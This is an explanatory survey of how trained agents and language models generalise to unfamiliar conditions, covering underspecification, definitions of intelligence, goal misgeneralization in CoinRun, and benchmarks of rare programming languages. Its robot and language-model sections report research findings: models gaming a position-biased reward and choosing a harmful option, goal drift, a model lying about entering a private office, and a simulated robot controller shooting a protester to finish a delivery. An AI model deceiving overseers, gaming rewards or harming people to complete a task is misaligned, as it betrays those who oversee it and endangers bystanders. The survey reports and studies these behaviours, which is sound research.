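In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on familiar data. These models may still behave very differently on new data.

One example is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the number of people each infected person infects per day and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose one disease has $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$, and another has $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. Both grow at a rate of 0.2, or about 22% a day, so they can't be told apart from early case counts. But if everyone is susceptible at the start, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and under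 5% at the peak of the second. More early case counts wouldn't help much to distinguish them, but a few observations of how long patients stay infectious would.

Neural networks, which have many more settings, have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. They also repeated only the last stage of training 30 times for a larger model that had already learned from about 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy on a standard test and on altered or unusual pictures, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

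| Test pictures | 50 smaller models | 30 larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The smaller models' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on standard ones. A copy's score on standard pictures did not reliably predict its score on the altered ones. The larger models were much more accurate, but their scores still varied more on unfamiliar pictures. The variation was modest for changes in brightness and for unusual settings, so underspecification matters much more for some changes than for others.

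Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks did help on the training data, so any well-trained copy would tend to use them. With underspecification, one copy may use a poor shortcut while another avoids it. Ben-David's bound can't distinguish such copies, because it gives the same limit to every rule with the same source error. Testing one copy of a robot's policy on damaged legs therefore shows more about that copy than about what the same training would produce next time.

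### Two definitions of general ability

These results concern one task at a time, whereas a claim that a machine can handle unfamiliar problems in general needs a standard that covers many tasks. Shane Legg, who later co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express it as a weighted sum:

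$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

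By this standard, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it earns almost no reward outside chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit easy patterns almost anywhere. The score doesn't depend on where a goal came from, since every environment supplies its own rewards. A machine could therefore score well without the self-generated norms that Barandiaran and colleagues require.

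Legg and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can compute $K$ exactly. A deeper problem is that program length, and so $K$, depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, imagine an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. A suitably contrived language can give this environment 99.9% of the weight. Agents then score above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on their first action, however cleverly they act afterwards. For any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, one can choose a language that brings its score as close to the maximum as desired.

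These languages are clearly unnatural, but Leike and Hutter report that an attempt to define a natural one failed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the preference for simplicity on which the weights are based, although it supports the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to measuring skill alone, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill without much ability to generalise. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its prior knowledge and experience to gain skill at tasks it could not prepare for. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, but one needs ten rounds and the other ten million. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner is more intelligent. Cully's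 robot seems very efficient when it finds a new gait in about eight trials, but much less so if one counts the 20 million simulated trials used to build its map.

The definition also gives more credit for tasks that differ more from earlier experience. Chollet measures this difficulty as the share of the shortest solution that the system would still have to work out after finding the best solution to its training tasks. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that this share also depends on the programming language. If the missing part takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to both lengths, it becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Fixing one language in advance would avoid the inconsistency, but nobody could compute the lengths exactly. Gurevich thinks Chollet's approach can do without this formalism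 and treats it mainly as inspiration.

Even the informal version needs a fair way to compare experience. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that learning well may mean different things for people and AI systems. For example, it is hard to say how many years of childhood equal a trillion words of training text. Chollet's practical answer was the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of puzzles, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

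### Chaining familiar steps

A problem can be unfamiliar as a whole even though every step of its solution is familiar. Someone who can translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German without having seen an example. If machines can combine steps in this way, they may be able to solve far more problems than they trained on.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a bound for language models that write out their intermediate steps. The models learn from examples of single steps and then have to complete a chain of $T$ steps:

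$$R_{\text{final}}\le\frac{Bk}{\ln 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_i$$

$R_i$ is the average loss on step $i$ when all earlier steps are correct, and $R_{\text{final}}$ is the loss on the final answer. The loss is low when the model gives each correct token (a word or word fragment) a high probability. $B$ is the maximum loss and $k$ is the number of tokens per step. The factor in front of the sum doesn't depend on the length of the chain.

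The proof bounds the chance that the model makes a first mistake. Until then, every intermediate result it uses is correct, so each step is a familiar case. The final answer can be wrong only if a first mistake occurs at some step, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the chances at each step.

This sum can still become large. If each step is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and one error ruins the answer, a 50-step chain is right with probability

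$$0.99^{50}\approx0.61$$

If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step chain is right only 37% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% would make a 50-step chain right 95% of the time. The results change if errors are not independent. With 99% accuracy per step, 99% of 50-step chains would be right if the same 1% of problems caused every error, but only 50% would be right if no chain contained more than one error. A system that checks and corrects its work could do better than any of these figures suggest.

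Like Ben-David's bound, this one can be true but uninformative. With 50 steps of 20 tokens each, it gives no useful limit unless the model assigns an average probability of about 99.93% to each correct token. Liang and colleagues show that the part of the bound due to limited training data grows only with $\sqrt{T/n}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of examples per step, because one model learns all the steps. A chain four times as long doubles this part, but the errors that even the best available model makes still add up with each step. The theory does not cover reinforcement learning or searching among several solutions, which many current systems use.

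The main experiment used strings of six Greek letters and five operations, such as reversing a string or doubling each letter. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, trained on short chains of these operations and was tested on 500 new chains of each length. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
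| Three-step chains, written out | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three-step chains, answer only | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

Writing out the steps greatly improved the model's accuracy on long chains. It also helped the model use an operation that it had practised only in isolation. When one operation never appeared in the training chains, the model solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step chains, depending on which operation was left out. But when the written steps omitted the current string and the remaining operations, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%.

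The model trained on single steps did much worse on long chains than it would have if its errors were independent. Its 91.8% accuracy on three steps implies about 97% per step, which would give 77% on nine steps. Its actual accuracy on nine steps was only 22.3%, equivalent to 85% per step. A likely reason is that long chains make the individual steps less familiar, since the list of remaining operations is longer and repeated doubling produces longer strings. Training on three-step chains reduced this problem but did not remove it.

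Liang and colleagues also trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights got 79% right after training with written steps and 19% after training on answers alone. But it had scored 64% before either training, and the training problems were closely related to the test, so this is weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems.

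If the distribution of the steps themselves also changes, the bound gains a term for each step that measures the change, much like the distance in Ben-David's bound. This may help explain why the best models in *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) solved all 80 programming problems in Python but at most 11% of them in obscure languages. A model may be able to find the right method for such a problem and still fail because it can't reliably write the individual instructions.

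## Trained agents tested in worlds they have not seen

Theory sets only loose limits on how badly a trained system can perform in unfamiliar conditions, so researchers mostly rely on experiments. They train an agent by reward in one set of simulated worlds, stop the training, and test the agent in worlds it has not seen. Their findings depend greatly on how the new worlds differ from the training worlds.

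### How many levels it takes to learn a game

An agent trained and tested on the same few game levels can score well by memorising moves. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* avoids this with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates at random. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, always for 200 million time steps, and then tested them on new levels.

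In almost every game, agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. The gap shrank as the researchers added training levels, but closing it took as many as 10,000. In many games, adding levels eventually raised the score on the training levels too, even though a larger set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to a varied set working as a kind of curriculum, with some levels preparing the agent for others.

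They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. In most games these agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making real progress. But tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Procgen's test levels are new to the agent but come from the same generator as the training levels, so they are not out-of-distribution. A good score shows that the agent has learned the game beyond the particular levels it trained on, but not how it would perform if the generator changed.

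### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, then moved the coin to a random reachable place.

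The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same rewards, so the rewards didn't favor either behavior, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that chose at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, because many coins lie on the way. Armstrong and colleagues attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

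Langosco and colleagues compared their trained agent with a different baseline, an agent that acts as if the coin were invisible. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than the baseline did, so it may not have been completely indifferent to coins.

The researchers also tested whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall where the coin had always been. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. The part that chose the agent's moves had therefore learned to use the rightward direction as a substitute for the coin, while the part that estimated reward had learned to use the wall.

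Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomness helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find them anywhere in the level.

### Failures of ability and failures of aim

CoinRun shows that an agent's ability can carry over to new conditions when its aim doesn't, but the score doesn't distinguish failures of ability from failures of aim. An agent that heads for the coin but dies on the way in 41% of levels would score 59%, and so would one that never dies but runs past the coin in 41%. The first needs to get better at jumping, but the second already jumps well, and more practice on the usual levels would not improve its aim.

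Langosco and colleagues therefore counted the two failures separately, recording a failure of ability when the agent died or got stuck, and a failure of aim when it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. They argue that a failure of aim can be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skill to cause a bad result, while an incapable one causes only accidents.

To make the distinction precise, they applied the calculation from *Agents and Devices* to four kinds of route through a grid. The calculation compares how well goals and fixed rules predict the same behaviour. As before, lower numbers mean better predictions.

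| Route | Goal-seekers | Fixed rules | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

By this measure, an agent with the wrong goal still clearly counts as an agent, but one that has lost its way does not. However, the researchers constructed these routes themselves, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds. The CoinRun agent would do worse on the test in *Discovering Agents*, because its network has no memory and it would keep running right however many coins it missed, until somebody retrained it.

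The right goal for an agent to learn isn't always obvious. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training didn't settle whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

### Predicting which aim an agent will learn

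Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices more systematically. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes, some in one stage and some in two stages with a second goal object. They then offered every agent all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes not used in training.

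If an agent's choices are coherent, a single score $s$ for each object should be enough to predict them:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If the scores differ by 2, for example, the agent should choose $A$ about 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of cases. The agents' training did not require them to be so consistent about unfamiliar objects.

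These agents followed shape more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem, so there seems to be no simple rule about which feature agents will prefer. They also kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, and swapping the stages could change their final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history using a model with only a few variables. That is encouraging, but the mazes are tiny and the researchers knew in advance which features to look at.

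When a designer doesn't know which features will cause trouble, including a few unusual levels in training may not prevent it, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows. Suppose the best possible score in each level is 1 and the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels. An agent that ignores coins loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible score could produce that agent. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may not be enough in other environments.

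Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead propose repeatedly choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result. An agent that ignores coins falls furthest short where the coin has moved, so training concentrates on those levels until the agent goes for the coin. They prove that nearly perfect training of this kind prevents the agent from pursuing the wrong goal in any level the generator can produce, as long as the reward is also right in the unusual levels. Existing methods only approximate this training. In grid-world experiments, they did better than training on random levels but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

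### The same failure in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They trained models by reward on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the answers shuffled. One model, Llama 3.1-8B, fell from 82% accuracy to 31%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and chose A 94% of the time.

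Many of the models could still do the mathematics. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, a second language model used as a judge rated the written reasoning as supporting the right answer but the final choice as wrong in about 66% of cases. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put this at 19%. On another prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose a harmful option 84% of the time when it was labelled A and never when it was labelled B, because the training had taught it to prefer an answer's position rather than harmful content. Some larger models kept high accuracy despite the same training, but size alone didn't determine which models kept their accuracy.

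Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues ran a more artificial experiment in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They trained a small model to play two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. Further training by reward on questions labelled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. Accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the model now nearly always answered as Alice. The researchers planted this failure, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it happens naturally, but it does show that training can destroy performance on a familiar task without removing the ability.

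All of these models are small by current standards. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested more capable ones as simulated stock traders and found that they mostly kept to their assigned goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But many drifted from that goal when the researchers first gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

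### Agents that adapt during the test

The CoinRun agent could not learn from its misses. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a DeepMind agent that gets several attempts at each unfamiliar task and can use what happened in earlier ones. On 30 hand-written tasks kept out of its training, AdA's median score rose with more attempts about as steeply as human players' did. It improved on over 80% of the wider task set. A first-attempt score alone would not have shown this ability, or LocoFormer's recovery after a fall.

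AdA's tasks all belonged to one simulated world. In *SIMA 2*, SIMA Team (2025) tested an agent in entire games that it hadn't trained on. SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, Google's language model. Like a human player, it sees the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing, across seven commercial games and three research environments.

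The team distinguishes a new starting point in a familiar game, where the menus and objects stay the same, from a game in which all of these are new. For the harder test, it used ASKA, a Viking survival game, and 50 tasks in Minecraft, each with 15 different starting configurations. Gemini's training data contained a great deal about Minecraft, so SIMA 2 had to learn to use that information to act in the game. ASKA came out only in 2024, so the training data is less likely to have contained much about it, although gathering wood and building huts resemble tasks in the training games. The team reports that SIMA 2 generalised robustly to unseen games, with a much smaller gap to human players than the first SIMA had.

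SIMA 2 can also practise in an unfamiliar game without human demonstrations or scores. One Gemini model proposes tasks, another scores the attempts, and SIMA 2 then trains on its own experience. The goals still come from outside the agent.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds that another program, Genie 3, generated for the test, so those scenes can't have been in its training data. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announces a successor with more advanced physics. Generated worlds could provide an almost unlimited supply of unseen tests, though the generator itself learned from existing material.

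### Language models in control of a robot

By late 2026, general-purpose language models could control a simulated human-shaped robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of ten tasks, such as playing a melody on a toy piano, watering plants and loading a dishwasher. The robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, a model gets five practice episodes and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each one with only those files.

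The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41, a difference too small to rank those two. Astra succeeded in every episode of the piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in only 31 of 70 episodes on the other tasks. Across all the models, the robots put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

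Because the models have practised each task, the test is closer to Procgen's new levels than to SIMA 2's new games. The result also depends on the tools the model is given. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

A robot can do the wrong thing because its model misunderstands the scene or because the model is willing to do something bad. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found both problems in tests designed to provoke failures. Claude models nearly always behaved well when they read about six everyday situations, but they behaved much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. They often misunderstood their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Misperception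 can't explain why Fable 5.1, in 62 of 100 runs, denied entering a private office that it knew or suspected it had entered.

Success at the task can also hide such behaviour. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) asked models to deliver a package with a simulated robot. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance and then carried on with the delivery. A test that counted only delivered packages would not have distinguished it from three other models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which never shot anyone.

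### What a simulator controls and what it leaves out

Simulation lets researchers change one thing at a time, so Langosco and colleagues could move a coin without changing the rest of the level. It also let Armstrong and colleagues repeat their test 50,000 times. Researchers can also use it for experiments that would be irresponsible to run on a real street, such as the one with the gun.

Generated worlds can surprise an agent only in ways their program allows. In Procgen, the same action in the same state always has the same result, whereas a cup in a real robot's grip sometimes slips. A generator can vary the room and the lighting, but it will include a waxed floor only if its designers thought of one, and a waxed floor was enough to make a well-tested gait fail on Cully's robot.

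Time also matters more outside a simulator, which can pause while a model works out its next move. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that slow reasoning and internet connections cause long delays between a language model's commands, and suggests that controlling robots this way may be less reliable than using established robotic systems. But progress is fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and reports that the best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of their tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has an interest in the subject, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

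## Language models tested on problems built to be unfamiliar

The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun knew exactly which levels their agent had trained on. Testers of commercial language models usually don't know what the models trained on, and scores alone are a poor guide to it. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The models did worse on the 2025 problems, although human contestants did better on them. The 2024 problems may have been in the training data, but the scores aren't enough to confirm it.

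Even a new problem may break down into familiar parts. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) point out that most problems can be broken down in several ways, some much easier than others. Multiplying 25 by 16 takes several steps for someone who works digit by digit, two for someone who multiplies by 4 twice, and none for someone who remembers that the answer is 400. A tester who sees only the answer can't tell how much reasoning it took.

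### Random problems with a known number of steps

Koplow and colleagues designed a task with only one route to the answer. It uses arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. A hidden formula adds terms, each of which is a switch multiplied by three of twelve data bits. The model has to find the next term from the terms found so far and 32 rows of switches and data bits, each with the formula's result. In every row, the next term's switch is on and all later switches are off, so the next term is the only unknown one that can affect the result.

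A smaller version has four data bits and uses two of them in each term. Suppose the model already knows the first two terms of

$$f=s_1v_1v_2+s_2v_2v_3+s_3v_iv_j$$

and has to find $i$ and $j$ from these rows:

| Switches $s_1,s_2,s_3$ | Data bits $v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4$ | Result | Sum of known terms | Unknown term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

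The model is given only the first three columns and has to work out the other two. In the first row, the known terms add up to 1 and the result is 0, so the unknown term must be 1. Both of its data bits must therefore be 1 in that row, which leaves $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_4$ as candidates. The second row leaves $v_1$, $v_3$ and $v_4$. Only $v_1$ and $v_4$ fit both rows, so the third term is $s_3v_1v_4$. A solver that ignored the known terms would treat the 0 in the first row as the value of the unknown term and rule out the right answer.

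Because the formulas are random, any given one is very unlikely to appear in training data, and the earlier terms give no hint about the next one. As the number of known terms grows, the method stays the same but requires more calculation. With 255 known terms, about half the earlier switches are on in each row, so the 32 rows contain roughly 4,000 products to calculate.

The table shows how often two advanced models found the next term, with and without the ability to write and run code. A random guess would be right once in 220 attempts.

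| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors ended four more of Sol's runs with code at 255 terms. Counting those as failures lowers its score there to 88%, still far above 1%.

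Small mistakes could account for much of this collapse when the models worked without code. If a model got each product right 99.9% of the time and any mistake ruined the answer, it would succeed about 79% of the time with 15 known terms but less than 2% of the time with 255. The models could write programs that solved the long problems, so they evidently had a method that worked.

Koplow and colleagues tested whether models could succeed with a correct program in front of them but no way to run it. They let two small Qwen models solve a step with code, left the program and its output in the conversation, and then gave the models the next step with code execution switched off. Neither model got more than 0.4% right, even with three chances to revise its answer, so their earlier success had depended on running the program.

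The task tests one step at a time and supplies all the correct earlier terms, so it doesn't show that a model with code could recover a whole 255-term formula. The task is also exact calculation, which computers do best. A legal dispute without a precedent can't be reduced to a short program, and tools might help much less there.

### Familiar problems in rare programming languages

Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench asks language models to solve simple problems in unusual programming languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a tape of memory cells and change their contents. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. A Shakespeare program is written as a play. In May 2026 the code-sharing site GitHub listed 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck, 125 tagged Whitespace and 11 tagged Shakespeare. Companies also have little commercial reason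 to train models on such languages.

The best models solved every problem in Python. In the rare languages, even with a full manual for each, they solved only a few problems, all from the easiest of four levels, which included tasks such as adding two numbers. Their Brainfuck programs usually ran but often gave the wrong output, and none of their Whitespace programs was valid.

Three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. In an early version of the work, Sharma and Chopra inferred that examples mostly activate what a model learned in training rather than teach it anything new. Examples helped more in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 study of four other languages, where they raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. But Pyth derives from Python, so Sharma and Chopra think the models could draw on their training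 on Python.

A later study suggests that the pessimistic reading was much too strong. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave coding agents the same problems in four of the languages. The agents could test their work as often as they liked and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, including all 80 in Whitespace, a language in which it had solved none in the earlier tests.

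The strongest agents often avoided writing the rare language themselves. On a Brainfuck problem that required adding two integers, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, the agent could name memory cells and reuse routines that worked. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and they tested how much it mattered by forbidding it. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems the agents solved.

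| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Through a Python program | 64 | 79 |
| Through a JavaScript program | 63 | 77 |
| Through a Rust program | 55 | 79 |
| Directly | 27 | 29 |

Metaprogramming explains only part of the improvement. GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems when it wrote the code directly, compared with at most 6% in the earlier tests, which allowed five rounds of corrections. Working freely with files and test runs seems to have helped a great deal by itself.

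Weaker agents needed more than a description of the strategy. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without a written description, but 64 with a library of helper code drawn from the stronger agents' work. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the description and to 53 with the library, while Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could apparently use the helper code but not write it themselves, and Haiku could do neither. Tools do not guarantee success. Unlimited test runs didn't help Haiku much, and the best score in any language in Sharma and Chopra's first tests of coding agents was 13.8%.

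The agents' results also make it doubtful that rarity explains the difficulty. Sonnet solved every Whitespace problem and 70% of the Shakespeare problems but only 15% of those in Brainfuck, by far the most common of the three languages. It probably matters more that long programs are awkward to write in Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra suggest separating the two causes by inventing a language and varying how much of it a model is trained on.

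When its first method failed, Opus wrote a generator without being told to, much as the six-legged robot compensated for a lost leg.

### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

Researchers who can't see a model's original training data can still add their own training and test whether the model improves on other problems. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, using two models of about 8 billion weights each and three kinds of reasoning. For deduction, the models looked for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. For induction, they predicted the next number in a sequence. For abduction, they worked back from a goal to facts that would make it true.

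The models learned from solutions written by two larger "teacher" models. Most versions trained on only one of three kinds of task. Cao and colleagues then tested these versions on the other two and on five sets of questions in ordinary language, including detective puzzles.

Training on deduction carried over best to the other kinds of reasoning. Across 16 combinations of model, teacher and training method, it improved induction and abduction in nine cases each. Training on abduction improved deduction in four cases and induction in five. On the ordinary-language questions, the largest gain was 14.6 points, but the kind of training made little difference on average. The better of the two models scored at best 70.1% after deduction training, 69.5% after induction training and 69.3% after abduction training. Deduction training also prepared that model better than abduction training did for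 the detective puzzles, which depend on abduction, with best scores of 44.5% and 38.6% respectively.

Poor examples may be part of the reason. Cao and colleagues didn't remove wrong solutions from the training data, and one teacher, a Llama model, could solve only 16% of the abduction problems and 33% of the deduction problems. Yet the students trained on this teacher's deduction examples, most of which were probably wrong, had the best averages on ordinary-language questions. They must have learned something besides correct answers, perhaps to stick to the stated premises. The study also used only one type of puzzle for each kind of reasoning, so the result may apply to logical formulas more than to deduction in general.

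In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined whether training a model on mathematics improves its performance in science and programming. Reinforcement learning teaches a model little about a hard problem if all its attempts fail, because every attempt then earns the same reward. The researchers therefore split each of 1,024 hard problems into four parts of increasing difficulty and rewarded the model for every part it solved before its first failure. The table gives the percentage scores of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights.

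| Test | Before training | Standard reinforcement learning | Problems split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 41.4 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 82.9 | 84.2 | 89.0 |
| Harder programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 19.8 | 24.1 | 24.6 |
| Average | 47.2 | 48.4 | 51.7 |

Standard training raised the average score but lowered the science score, a loss that the average alone would not show. The new method improved all three scores, though it beat standard training by only half a point on the harder programming problems.

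Both studies began with models already trained on enormous amounts of text, almost certainly including detective stories and computer programs, and HumanEval has been public since 2021. The results are therefore good evidence that practice in one area can improve performance in another, but weak evidence that the second area was unfamiliar. The extra training may only have made existing knowledge easier to use.

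### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can also test a model beyond its experience by making a known puzzle longer. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved swapping two sets of checkers, ferrying people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

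Shojaee and colleagues compared "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer, with versions of the same models that don't. On short puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium length, but beyond a certain length both kinds scored zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they had up to 64,000 tokens available. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

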